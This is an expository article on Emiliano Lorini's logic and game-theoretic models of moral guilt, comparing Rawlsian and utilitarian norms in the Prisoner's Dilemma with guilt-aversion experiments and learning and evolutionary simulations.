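# Emiliano Lorini's formal models of guilt and moral emotions in strategic interaction

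## Guilt as a motive in games: the background

Emiliano Lorini is an Italian researcher in artificial intelligence who uses logic and game theory to model how people and machines make decisions that affect one another. His *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a doctorate in cognitive sciences from Siena and, since 2019, a post as senior researcher of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse. From 2012 to 2014 he led EmoTES, a project on emotions in strategic interaction, with 200,000 euros from the French National Research Agency. In *Emotions in social interaction*, his summary for the agency, Lorini called feelings such as guilt, remorse, envy and anger "strategic emotions", which arise when the value of one person's choice depends on what another chooses. The team wanted a psychological theory of how people ascribe these emotions to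 others, a logical model of them, and artificial agents whose decisions respond to them. The project's list of members, *Partners*, includes Benoit Gaudou and Eunate Mayor, with whom Lorini built his first simulation of guilt.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose as well. Its most famous example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, is also the game in which Lorini and his colleagues study guilt. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, used these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

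| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional names. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation T = 3, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S = 0. Each player gets the reward R = 2 if both cooperate and the punishment P = 1 if both defect. For example, these payoffs arise when each player has a token worth 1 to them and 2 to the other player, and chooses whether to hand it over (cooperate) or keep it (defect).

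A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is the best reply either way, so a player who cares only about these payoffs doesn't need to guess what the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others', so nobody gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here, so two selfish players end up with 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each.

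That conclusion depends on the assumption that players are selfish. Gaudou and colleagues point out that people repay gifts and take revenge even when dealing with complete strangers, at a cost to themselves and with no expectation of later reward. To allow for this, a modeller has to separate what a player earns from what a player wants. In *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) use "payoff" for the material result, usually money, and "utility" for what the player tries to maximise. Guilt leaves the material payoffs unchanged but changes how the player values them.

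### Two kinds of guilt

In economics, "guilt aversion" usually means the wish not to let other people down. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) gave this interpersonal guilt aversion its standard general form. I let you down if my choice leaves you with less money than you expected before play began. The guilt I try to avoid is the part of that shortfall that my choice caused, multiplied by a number for how sensitive I am to guilt.

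Their later survey gives the example of a traveller who takes a taxi from a foreign airport and decides on a tip. Her utility is the money left in her wallet, minus her sensitivity times the amount by which the tip falls short of what the driver expects. Say she has 20 euros, the driver expects 3, and her sensitivity is 2. A tip of 3 leaves her with a utility of 17. A tip of 2 saves a euro, but guilt lowers her utility by 2, for a total of 16. A tip of 5 lowers her utility to 15, since a tip of 3 already leaves her with no guilt. With any sensitivity above 1, she tips what she thinks the driver expects.

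In a country where taxi drivers expect no tip, the same traveller keeps her 20 euros and feels no guilt, however sensitive to it she is, because there is no expectation to disappoint. Another traveller, whose own rule is to tip people who serve her, feels guilty if she pays only the fare, even though the driver is content. The two also behave differently where drivers have come to expect lavish tips from tourists. The first traveller gives the lavish tip, while the second may think the custom exploits tourists and give her usual amount.

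Lorini calls the second traveller's feeling moral guilt. In his survey article *Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions* (2017), he describes it as the emotion of someone who believes that she is responsible for violating a moral value. If she believes that somebody else is responsible, the emotion is reproach. The definition does not depend on what the injured party expected, or require that any injured party notice the violation.

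The difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. The following example is not Battigalli and Dufwenberg's own, but it applies their formula to the payoffs above. Suppose Bob correctly reads what Ann expects. If Ann cooperates and expects Bob to cooperate, she expects 2. If Bob defects, she gets 0, so he lets her down by 2. Defecting is then worth 3 minus twice his sensitivity to guilt, while cooperating is worth 2, so he cooperates if his sensitivity exceeds one half. Now suppose Ann cooperates on principle and fully expects Bob to defect. She expects 0 and gets 0 if he defects. Because defecting does not let her down, Bob defects and gets 3, however sensitive he is to guilt.

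This kind of guilt also cannot eliminate mutual defection as an equilibrium. If both players expect to earn 1 and both do, neither has a reason to feel guilty. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved more generally that, in games where players move simultaneously and chance has no role, every equilibrium in non-random choices that exists when players care only about money remains an equilibrium when they also want to avoid letting each other down. Interpersonal guilt can make cooperation stable among people who expect it of each other, but it doesn't give people who expect defection a reason to cooperate.

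Battigalli and Dufwenberg also modelled guilt from blame, in which I am troubled by how far you think I meant to let you down. In their example, Cleo has two dollars, and Ann and Bob can each steal from her or abstain. A lone thief gets both dollars, and two thieves get one each. Cleo expects to keep her money, and if it is stolen she will see that it is gone but not who took it. If Ann and Bob dislike letting her down, a sensitivity above 1 is enough to keep both from stealing, since a lone thief gains 2 and suffers guilt of more than 2. If they only dislike blame, the sensitivity has to be at least 2, because Cleo has two suspects and at least one of them will get half the blame or less. To a person who simply holds that stealing is wrong, it makes no difference whether Cleo can identify the thief or whether she already expected to lose the money.

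The best-known evidence that people have the interpersonal kind of motive is an experiment that Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) report in *Promises and Partnership*. Player A can stay out, and then both get 5 dollars. If A comes in, player B can take 14 dollars and leave A nothing, or settle for 10 and roll a die that gives A 12 dollars with a chance of five in six. An A who is sure that B will roll expects 10 dollars on average. B's guilt from not rolling is therefore 10 times B's estimate of A's trust (a number from 0 to 1), times B's sensitivity to guilt. This guilt outweighs the 4 dollars that B gains by not rolling when sensitivity times estimated trust exceeds 0.4. If B promises to roll and thinks that A believes it, estimated trust goes up, and so does the guilt of breaking the promise. In some sessions the experimenters let B send A a written message before A chose. They also asked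 the players to guess what the others would do or believe, and paid 5 dollars for a good guess. Beliefs and choices were related as guilt aversion predicts, with and without messages, and promises greatly increased cooperation.

The causation behind that pattern can also run the other way, since a person who intends to roll anyway may assume that everybody expects it of her. In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008) designed an experiment to separate the explanations and found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises. He concluded that people have a preference for keeping their word as such. That looks much more like Lorini's moral guilt than like a fear of letting someone down, since the promise counts whatever the other person expects. But Vanberg tested promises, and people may keep a promise for reasons that have little to do with either kind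 of guilt.

The two kinds of guilt also require different formal tools. When guilt depends on expectations, the same outcome can have a different utility depending on what the players believe about each other. Ordinary game theory doesn't allow this, so Battigalli and Dufwenberg use an extension of it, psychological game theory, in which beliefs are part of the utility function. Lorini's moral guilt depends only on which outcome the players reach and which outcomes they could have reached instead, so he can include it by changing the numbers in the payoff table and then look for Nash equilibria in the usual way. However, this method can't represent some reasonable moral rules. Someone might well hold "Do not disappoint people" as her own norm, but no table of outcomes can express it, because whether she has broken it depends on what other people were hoping for.

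### Emotions that affect a choice in advance

Guilt comes after an action, so a model of guilt as a motive has to explain how it can influence the decision to act. Lorini's article follows a classification by the psychologists Scott Rick and George Loewenstein of the ways emotions affect decisions. Some emotions are present while a person decides. For example, a child leaves the sweets alone because he is afraid of punishment, or a woman still in a bad mood after quarrelling with a colleague refuses a beggar on her way home. An anticipated emotion is one that the person predicts but doesn't yet feel. In Lorini's example, a researcher in Paris accepts a professorship in the United States because she thinks she would regret turning it down.

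The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden turned this idea into a theory of decision in 1982, and David Bell proposed a similar one the same year. In these theories, regret comes from comparing what I got with the better result another choice would have brought. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bell described a decision maker who will give up some money to avoid that feeling. The utility of an option has two parts, its ordinary value and an adjustment for the regret that might follow.

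A made-up lottery ticket shows how this works. It costs 1 euro and has a one in 200 chance of paying 100, so on average the buyer loses 50 cents. A man has followed the same number for years and will know if it comes up. If he skips the draw and his number wins, he has missed 99 euros. If he buys and loses, he regrets 1 euro. If regret is proportional to the sum missed, he still shouldn't buy, because his expected regret is 99/200 of a euro for skipping and 199/200 for buying, which makes a bad bet look worse. If large regrets weigh more than proportionally, say with the square of the sum, the figures become about 49 for skipping and 1 for buying, and he buys the ticket. This is one reason Loomes and Sugden wanted a regret curve that bends upward.

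Lorini's formula for guilt has the same structure as their formula for regret. Gaudou and colleagues start from the material payoff and adjust it for the guilt that the outcome would cause. They left out the upward bend to keep the model simple, which makes the penalty proportional. This would be a serious limitation for regret, because a proportional penalty can never reverse a choice between two options for someone who otherwise maximises average winnings. It matters much less for guilt. Regret compares amounts of the same thing that the player was already maximising, whereas guilt compares outcomes by how well they meet a norm, which may rank them quite differently from the material payoff. A proportional penalty for guilt can therefore change what the player does.

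The borrowing carries over the assumption that people correctly predict their own guilt. Someone who underestimates how bad she will feel will defect now and suffer later, and the formula has no separate term for that mistake.

### Desires and moral values

Guilt can counter self-interest only if an agent has some other source of motivation. In Lorini's account of the mind, preferences have two separate sources, desires and moral values. A desire is the thought of something pleasant, which attracts the person towards it, as when someone imagines eating sushi and sets off for the restaurant. A moral value is a view that some state of affairs is good in itself and that one ought to promote it. It need not be pleasant to fulfil or physically painful to violate.

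Desires and moral values can conflict. Lorini's example is Adam and Eve, who are tempted by the fruit but obliged to leave it alone. He distinguishes this from a conflict between two moral values, such as that of a Catholic soldier who feels bound to defend his country and also bound not to kill. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves the first kind of conflict for a player with a norm of fairness, who desires the payoff of 3 but morally values an outcome that is better for both players.

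Lorini took the division between desires and values from the economist John Harsanyi, who distinguished a person's ethical preferences from her personal ones. In the slides for a talk, *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, Lorini (2017) presents it alongside an alternative from Amartya Sen, who treats a moral value as a ranking of whole sets of preferences. On Sen's view, a smoker expresses a moral value when she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Harsanyi's version is far easier to calculate with, because it combines desires and values into a single utility and only their relative weight has to vary. Lorini's agents range from the purely hedonistic, who consider only their desires, to the purely moral, who consider only their values.

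Some of these values, such as a sense of fairness, may be innate, and Lorini cites social scientists who think so. Others begin as rules of a group, as in his example of tax. A citizen knows that her country requires people to pay, and she thinks of herself as one of its citizens, so she comes to impose the duty on herself. She then pays partly because she thinks she ought to, and not just for fear of a fine. Lorini calls this norm internalisation, which he defines in his slides as following norms "with no external enforcement", meaning without fear of punishment or of a damaged reputation. People who have internalised the norm would keep paying even if the tax office stopped checking, unlike those who paid only out of fear.

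When strangers play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they face no fine for defecting and have no reputation to lose. A norm can therefore affect their choices only if they already hold it.

The tax story oversimplifies how people acquire norms. Many tax evaders know the rule and sincerely identify with their country, but still don't pay. Lorini's game models allow for this by making internalisation a matter of degree. Each player has a norm sensitivity, κ (kappa), which can be zero or any positive number. A player with κ = 0 may know the norm but not care about it. The models take κ as given. According to Lorini's article, people's moral sensitivity comes from culture or genes; in an artificial agent, the designer sets it.

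## How anticipated guilt changes the equilibria

To put moral guilt into a game, a modeller first chooses an ideality function I, which gives every outcome a number for how well it meets the norm. Then, for each outcome, she takes the highest ideality that a player could have reached by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stayed the same. The gap between that and the actual ideality, multiplied by the player's norm sensitivity κ, is the guilt. Subtracting it from the material payoff gives guilt-dependent utility, which the player tries to maximise. Lorini writes this as

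Guilt_i(s) = κ_i × [max I(s′_i, s_−i) − I(s)]

U*_i(s) = U_i(s) − Guilt_i(s)

where s is the outcome, s_−i is what everyone except player i chose, and the maximum runs over all the choices s′_i that player i could have made. Gaudou and colleagues use the opposite sign: they take the actual ideality minus the best one, which is never above zero, and add it to the payoff. The utilities come out the same.

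Lorini calls the gap the player's degree of responsibility. Because the comparison holds the others' choices fixed, a player is responsible only for what she could have changed alone. For the same reason, at least one of her options leaves her with no guilt, whatever the others do. The model therefore cannot represent a soldier who feels bound both to fight and not to kill, and who would feel guilty either way.

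### A norm that protects the worst-off player

The first norm comes from the philosopher John Rawls. As Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) describe it, a fair society allows economic inequalities only to the extent that they benefit its less advantaged members. Rawls was concerned with goods such as basic liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect. Gaudou and colleagues set that aside and let payoffs stand in for them, so that the ideality of an outcome is the payoff of whoever does worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, this gives:

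| You, other | Your payoff | Ideality | Best ideality you could have reached | Your guilt | Guilt-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2κ | 3 − 2κ |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 1 | κ | −κ |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3 − 2κ, so cooperating is a best reply if κ is at least 0.5. With S = 0, the general threshold for κ is (T − R)/R. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when both players meet the threshold. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −κ and defecting is worth 1, so defecting is the best reply and mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any κ.

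Two sufficiently sensitive players thus face a coordination game instead of a dilemma. Each wants to do what the other does, and both prefer mutual cooperation. If one player has a κ of zero, that player defects, and the other's best reply is to defect too, even if her κ is 10. She feels no guilt, because cooperating would have reduced the lowest payoff from 1 to 0. When both defect, each gets half of what mutual cooperation would have given them, but under this norm neither feels guilt because neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone.

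How much trust does a player need before she cooperates? Lorini's slides stop at the table of utilities, but the answer follows from it. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p − κ(1 − p) on average, and defecting is worth (3 − 2κ)p + (1 − p). For κ of at least 0.5, cooperating is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 + κ)/(3κ)

or, for other payoffs with S = 0, when p ≥ (1 + κ)P / [(1 + κ)(P + R) − T]. A player with κ = 0.5 cooperates only if she is certain that the other will. At κ = 1 she needs a probability of 2/3, and at κ = 2 an even chance. The requirement keeps falling as κ rises but never goes below 1/3, so no amount of norm sensitivity makes her cooperate with someone who is very likely to defect.

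Interpersonal guilt aversion leads to a similar set of equilibria. *Simple guilt and cooperation* (Peeters and Vorsatz, 2018) adds it to a general Prisoner's Dilemma and shows that, above a threshold of guilt, the game has three equilibria: mutual defection, mutual cooperation, and one in which both players randomise. The Rawlsian game also has a third equilibrium in which both players randomise. For example, if both have κ = 1, each cooperates with probability 2/3.

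Even the threshold for mutual cooperation is the same, because defecting on a trusting cooperator lets her down by R − S and lowers the worst-off player's payoff by the same amount. But a Rawlsian Bob also has a reason not to exploit Ann when she cooperates while expecting him to defect.

Peeters and Vorsatz also ran an experiment with three versions of the game. Players cooperated more when they expected the other player to cooperate and when they thought the other player expected them to cooperate, but these two beliefs were highly correlated. Rawlsian guilt would make a player respond only to the first belief, but because of this correlation, the player's behaviour would look much the same as if they responded to both.

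### A norm that adds up the payoffs

Gaudou and colleagues also tried a utilitarian norm based on Harsanyi's theory of morality, in which the ideality of an outcome is the sum of both players' payoffs. Mutual cooperation has an ideality of 4, mutual defection 2, and each outcome where only one player cooperates 3. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore lowers the sum by 1, whatever the other player does.

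| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 3 − κ | 1 − κ |

In the guilt-dependent utilities, defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, but guilt subtracts κ. Whatever she believes about the other player, she therefore does better to cooperate if κ is above 1 and to defect if it is below 1, and she is indifferent if it is exactly 1. This kind of guilt can eliminate mutual defection as an equilibrium, which Rawlsian guilt can't, but it leaves the player open to exploitation. A player with κ = 2 who meets a selfish player cooperates and earns 0 while the other earns 3. She feels no guilt, because her cooperation raised the total from 2 to 3.

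Harsanyi's formula allows unequal concern, because each player gives every person's payoff a weight between 0 and 1. Gaudou and colleagues call this weight a degree of empathy and set all the weights to 1. Suppose instead that a player gives her own payoff a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of k. If she cooperates, she gives up 1 and brings the other player 2, so ideality rises by 2k − 1. With k = 0.75, she needs a κ of 2 before she cooperates. If k is below one half, cooperating lowers ideality, and she would feel guilty for cooperating.

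The single threshold is also specific to these payoffs. For other payoffs, with the weights back at 1, a utilitarian player cooperates with a cooperator when κ is at least (T − R)/(2R − T − S), and with a defector when κ is at least (P − S)/(T + S − 2P), if both denominators are positive. Both fractions equal 1 here because cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1.

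With another common set of payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which Gaudou and colleagues did not use, the thresholds become 2 against a cooperator and 1/3 against a defector. A player with κ between these values cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators. For example, at κ = 1, she gets 3 from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 − 1 = 4 from defecting. Against a defector, she gets 0 from cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 from defecting.

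The norm implies this because defecting on a cooperator reduces the total only from 6 to 5, whereas cooperating with a defector raises it from 2 to 5. If both players have κ = 1, one exploits the other in every equilibrium without randomisation. Each cooperates only if she thinks the other's chance of cooperating is at most 2/3, so the more she trusts the other, the less willing she is to cooperate. The Rawlsian norm has no such reversal. With the new payoffs, its threshold moves from 0.5 to 2/3, and the game is still one of coordination.

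Both norms also require payoffs that are comparable between people. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, so Lorini's choice to fix S at 0 is harmless. But doubling only one player's payoffs, which in ordinary game theory would just change the units, can change who counts as worst off and what the total is.

### Does the exploited cooperator feel guilty?

One entry in the Rawlsian table looks wrong. A player who cooperates and meets a defector has guilt κ (κP in general), although she is the one who got nothing. She could have raised the lowest payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, and under the formula she is responsible for not doing so.

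The exploited cooperator's feeling looks more like regret than guilt. She is the worst-off player, so the gap in ideality is exactly the money she lost by trusting the other player, and regret theory compares the same two numbers. A strict Rawlsian could reply that it doesn't matter who the worst-off person is, and that people can have duties to themselves. But she can obviously blame the other player, and by Lorini's own definitions she should then feel reproach.

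In *Communication and Guilt in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Miettinen and Suetens had 140 students in Jena play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player earned 10 euros if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 16 and the other player 4. In some sessions, a lone defector also had to pay the other player 20 cents or 1 euro. Before choosing, each student could send a message proposing that both cooperate. They rated their guilt from 0 to 6 twice after choosing, before and after learning what the other player had done.

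Once participants knew the other player's choice, the median rating was above 0 only for those who had defected while the other cooperated. Their median was 1 without an agreement to cooperate and 2 with one. The median was 0 after mutual cooperation, after mutual defection, and among the 30 exploited cooperators, whether or not the pair had agreed to cooperate. Defectors who had broken an agreement had a median of 2 before they knew the other's choice. It dropped to 0 for those who learned that the other had defected too.

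With the basic payoffs, Rawlsian guilt would be 6κ for a lone defector, 2κ for an exploited cooperator and zero otherwise. The students' reports fit this except for the exploited cooperators. Utilitarian guilt fits much less well. A lone defector should feel no guilt, since 16 + 4 equals 10 + 10, while after mutual defection both players should feel guilt of 8κ, because either could have raised the total from 12 to 20. The students reported the opposite. Neither norm explains why an agreement made guilt stronger, because an agreement doesn't change the payoffs. The students also reported their guilt after the fact, so their reports bear on Lorini's model only if people predict their feelings reasonably well.

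Miettinen and Suetens mention a rule that would fit better. In *Aversion to norm-breaking*, López-Pérez (2008) assumes that people who break a cooperative norm feel guilty only when others have kept it. The lone defector would then be the only one to feel guilt. If we make that change to Lorini's table by setting the exploited cooperator's guilt to zero, both equilibria survive under the same conditions: mutual cooperation needs κ of at least 0.5, and mutual defection is always possible. But the lowest probability of cooperation at which a player cooperates becomes 1/(2κ), which is a lot less demanding:

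| κ | With the exploited cooperator's guilt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 1/10 |

Without the odd term, a player with κ = 5 would cooperate with someone who defects nine times out of ten. The term therefore protects sensitive players from exploitation, which matters once they have to learn whom to trust.

Under any norm, the best ideality a player could have reached depends only on what the others did, so it cancels out when she compares her own options. She therefore chooses as if she were maximising her material payoff plus κ times ideality, with no thought of guilt or responsibility. In the Rawlsian game, a player maximising that sum compares 2 + 2κ with 3 against a cooperator, and 0 with 1 + κ against a defector. The differences are the same as for a player who anticipates guilt, so someone who feels no guilt but likes fair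 outcomes would behave identically. Choices can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to measure feelings, as Miettinen and Suetens did.

### An experiment on guilt and equality

Choices can still show which norm people follow, if any. A useful case is an experiment by Stringhi (2026), who set interpersonal guilt aversion against inequity aversion, a dislike of having either more or less than the other person. The 128 participants at Bocconi University in Milan played a trust game. Player A either takes a safe amount or trusts player B, who can share the proceeds or take them. In the treatment group, A's payoffs were double those in the control group. These are the payoffs in euros, with A's first:

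| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| A trusts, B shares | 8, 8 | 16, 8 |
| A trusts, B takes | 0, 11 | 0, 11 |

B's own payoffs are the same in both groups, so a selfish B has no reason to behave differently. If B hates to disappoint, B should share more in the treatment, since A has more to lose. But B should share less if B dislikes inequality, because sharing in the treatment leaves B with half of what A gets.

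The doubling also keeps B's guilt from taking at least as large in the treatment as in the control, even if A is much less confident in the treatment that B will share. Stringhi (2024) explained in *Guilt and Fairness* that a selfish A who trusts must think B at least as likely to share as not. In the treatment, an even chance of 16 euros is worth 8 euros, as much as a certain 8 euros in the control.

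Participants played eight rounds, each with a new partner, and A and B chose simultaneously. Sharing fell from 44.1% of B's choices in the control group to 20.3% in the treatment group, and trusting fell from 34.4% of A's choices to 14.1%. The gap in sharing already appeared in the first round (44% against 16%), before anyone had experience of the game. B's average guess of the probability A assigned to sharing also fell, from 0.35 to 0.20. But multiplied by what A stood to gain, that guess comes to 2.80 euros in the control group and 3.20 in the treatment group, so interpersonal guilt aversion doesn't explain the drop in sharing even when the lower expectations are taken into account.

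Guilt aversion does predict one result that inequity aversion does not: Bs who thought that A expected sharing shared more. But the causation could run the other way, as it could in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. This experiment is also small, with only 32 Bs in each group, though the difference in sharing is large.

Stringhi did not test Lorini's model, which concerns moral guilt. The payoffs nevertheless make it possible to work out what that model would predict. Under the Rawlsian norm, a B who takes lowers the worst-off player's payoff from 8 to 0 in both groups, and gains 3 euros by doing so. B shares if κ is at least 3/8 in either case, so sharing shouldn't change. Nor should a Rawlsian A's willingness to trust, unless A's beliefs about B do: in both groups A trusts when the chance of sharing is at least one half, whatever A's κ. Other norms give other thresholds for B:

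| Ideality of an outcome | κ needed to share, control | κ needed to share, treatment | Predicted change in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the worst-off player | 3/8 | 3/8 | None |
| Sum of payoffs | 3/5 | 3/13 | Up |
| Minus the difference between payoffs | 3/11 | 1 | Down |

If the two groups were about equally sensitive to norms, neither of the norms Gaudou and colleagues used can explain the fall. A Rawlsian would accept a split of 16 and 8 over one of 0 and 11. In *Why Inequality Makes Cooperation Harder* (Prague University of Economics and Business), Stringhi says that people mainly reacted to an outcome they no longer saw as fair, and fairness in that sense means equality.

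The third norm in the table does predict the fall. Guilt about inequality leads to the same choices as inequity aversion that weighs being ahead and being behind equally, because the best reachable ideality cancels out here too. The experiment therefore counts against the Rawlsian and utilitarian norms as descriptions of these participants, but not against the guilt formula, which is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change depending on the norm. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test for distinguishing equality from Rawlsian fairness, because with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 an equality norm also turns it into a coordination game when κ is at least 1/3.

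## Testing guilt under learning and evolution

Under the Rawlsian norm, two sufficiently sensitive players can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and equilibrium analysis doesn't predict which. Gaudou and colleagues therefore simulated agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and learn by fictitious play. Each agent tracks how often a partner has cooperated, takes that share as the probability that the partner will cooperate next, and chooses the best reply. The mathematician George Brown introduced this rule in 1951 to solve zero-sum games. Gaudou and colleagues preferred it to an evolutionary rule partly because Cheung and Friedman had found that belief learning of this kind better explained the behaviour of experimental subjects.

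### How two learners settle

The following example applies the same rule to the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, though it is not from the simulation. Ann and Bob have the same norm sensitivity, but Ann happens to open by cooperating and Bob by defecting. With κ = 1, a player cooperates if the other has at least a 2/3 probability of cooperating. With κ = 10, the threshold is about 0.37.

| Round | Ann's estimate of Bob | Bob's estimate of Ann | Choices if κ = 1 (Ann, Bob) | Choices if κ = 10 (Ann, Bob) |
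|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | cooperate, defect | cooperate, defect |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | defect, cooperate | defect, cooperate |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate |
| 4 | 1/3 or 2/3 | 1/3 or 2/3 | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate |

In round two each does what the other did in round one, so again one cooperates and the other defects. By round three each has seen one cooperation and one defection. An even chance of cooperation is too low for players with κ = 1, so they defect from then on, which lowers both estimates further. Players with κ = 10 cooperate, and their estimates rise towards 1.

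Players with different sensitivities can go on missing each other for longer. In every such round exactly one of them cooperates, so their two estimates always add up to 1. They end up cooperating if the probabilities they require add up to less than 1, and defecting if the sum is more than 1. With these payoffs the condition for cooperation comes to

1/κ_Ann + 1/κ_Bob < 1

Two equally sensitive players therefore each need a κ above 2 to recover from a mismatched opening. A player with κ = 1 never recovers, however sensitive the partner is.

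Two players who both start by cooperating will continue to cooperate if each has a κ above 0.5, but if both start by defecting, neither ever has a reason to switch.

### The 2013 simulation

Gaudou and colleagues created 101 agents, one for each κ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. At each of 5,000 steps the program paired them at random, so any two agents met about 50 times. Agents chose blindly when they first met a partner and used fictitious play after that. They didn't know each other's κ, and they kept a separate record for each partner, so being cheated by one did not make them warier of others. Gaudou and colleagues measured an agent's success by its material payoff.

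With the utilitarian norm, learning made no difference, because the threshold of κ = 1 is the same whatever the partner does. The less guilt-averse agents earned more, because agents above the threshold kept cooperating with them and getting nothing. The set-up implies averages of about 2.8 per round for the ten agents below the threshold and 1.8 for the ninety above it.

With the Rawlsian norm, the more sensitive agents earned more. They stopped cooperating with partners who defected, and they could reach mutual cooperation with each other.

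Gaudou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times "without observing any variability in the results", and describe ranges of κ in which pairs always cooperate. These results are hard to reconcile with the agents' learning rule, fictitious play. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by changing alone, and Torsell notes in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* that fictitious play never leaves a strict equilibrium once it gets there. If agents toss a fair coin for their first move, a quarter of all pairs should start with mutual defection and stay there, and which pairs are stuck should vary between runs. Gaudou and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and the program may have handled the first move differently from the description.

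The comparison between agents holds either way. With coin-toss openings, the condition above gives long-run average payoffs per round of about 1 for an agent with κ = 0, 1.24 for κ = 1, 1.64 for κ = 2 and 1.68 for κ = 10. Most of the gain comes between κ = 1 and κ = 2, where agents start to recover from mismatched openings with most of their partners. The small gain above κ = 2 fits Gaudou and colleagues' remark that payoffs stop varying above a certain level of guilt aversion.

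The Rawlsian formula has the odd feature of making an exploited cooperator feel guilty, and in the simulation this guilt also leads the cooperator to stop sooner. Suppose a selfish agent happens to cooperate at the first meeting and defects ever after. A partner with κ = 10 is exploited twice and then stops cooperating, because the selfish agent has cooperated in only one of three meetings. If exploited cooperators felt no guilt, the same partner would need only a 0.05 probability that the selfish agent would cooperate, and would keep cooperating through at least 19 rounds of exploitation.

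Gaudou and colleagues concluded that Rawlsian values are the ones that emerge "from an evolutionary point of view", but their simulation does not model evolution, since no agent reproduces, dies or copies another. Also, 95 of the 101 agents have a κ above 0.5, so a sensitive agent has plenty of suitable partners. They left open how large a share of guilt-averse agents is needed to sustain cooperation.

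### From learning to evolution

Lorini studied the question with Roland Mühlenbernd, keeping the Rawlsian norm and fictitious play. In *The long-term benefits of following fairness norms*, a talk on the first stage of this work, Lorini (2015) reported that great sensitivity to the norm is beneficial in the long term, if agents have time to converge to mutual cooperation. Time matters because a sensitive agent may lose the first few rounds to a selfish one.

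For the second stage, Lorini and Mühlenbernd turned the repeated game into a meta-game, a single table that summarises how whole repeated games turn out when the players learn by fictitious play. They studied it with replicator dynamics, a model in which types that earn more than average become more common. Agents still choose according to their guilt-dependent utility, but their material payoffs determine how fast their type spreads. In his slides, Lorini reports that selection favours "relatively high values" of norm sensitivity. The 2018 article adds that sensitivity and cooperativeness can evolve together in a population that starts with only defectors.

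A much simpler meta-game than theirs shows what this involves. One type has a κ above 0.5, opens by cooperating and then uses fictitious play. The other always defects. Over ten rounds, they earn:

| | Against a guilt-prone agent | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt-prone agent** | 20 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 12 | 10 |

The guilt-prone agent loses 1 point in the first round against a defector and then defects too. If guilt-prone agents make up 20% of the population, they earn 11.2 on average and defectors earn 10.4. When each type reproduces in proportion to its earnings, the guilt-prone share rises to 21.2% in the next generation. At a share of 5%, guilt-prone agents earn 9.55 and defectors earn 10.1, so the guilt-prone share falls. It grows only when it starts above 1/9, or about 11%. For games of n rounds this threshold is 1/(n − 1), which is about 2% in 50-round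 games. In two-round games the threshold is 100%, so the guilt-prone share can never grow.

So a few guilt-prone cooperators who appear among constant defectors die out. Cooperation could still start there if sensitivity to guilt appears before the tendency to open by cooperating. An agent with a high κ who opens by defecting behaves exactly like a constant defector as long as everyone else defects, and earns the same 10 points. Suppose a newcomer then arrives who also has a κ above 2 but opens by cooperating. The newcomer gets 9 against a constant defector. Against a sensitive agent who opens by defecting, the newcomer gets 0 in the first round, 3 in the second and 2 in each of the other eight, for a total of 19. If more than 10% of the defectors are sensitive, even a single newcomer earns more than the average resident.

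This route still needs more than replicator dynamics, because types that earn the same payoff keep the same shares, so selection can't make hidden sensitivity more common. The sensitivity has to be present from the start or come from mutation or chance.

A bigger worry is that fictitious play makes agents naive, because they treat a partner's past choices as draws from a fixed distribution and never consider that the partner may be trying to manipulate them. If a schemer cooperates for four rounds and then defects for six, a partner with κ = 10 who opens by cooperating will cooperate for all ten rounds, since the schemer's observed rate of cooperation never falls below the required 0.37 in that time. The schemer earns 26 and the partner 8. A partner with κ = 1 would stop cooperating after two or three defections. So although high sensitivity is an advantage among simple learners, a population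 with schemers might well favour lower sensitivity.

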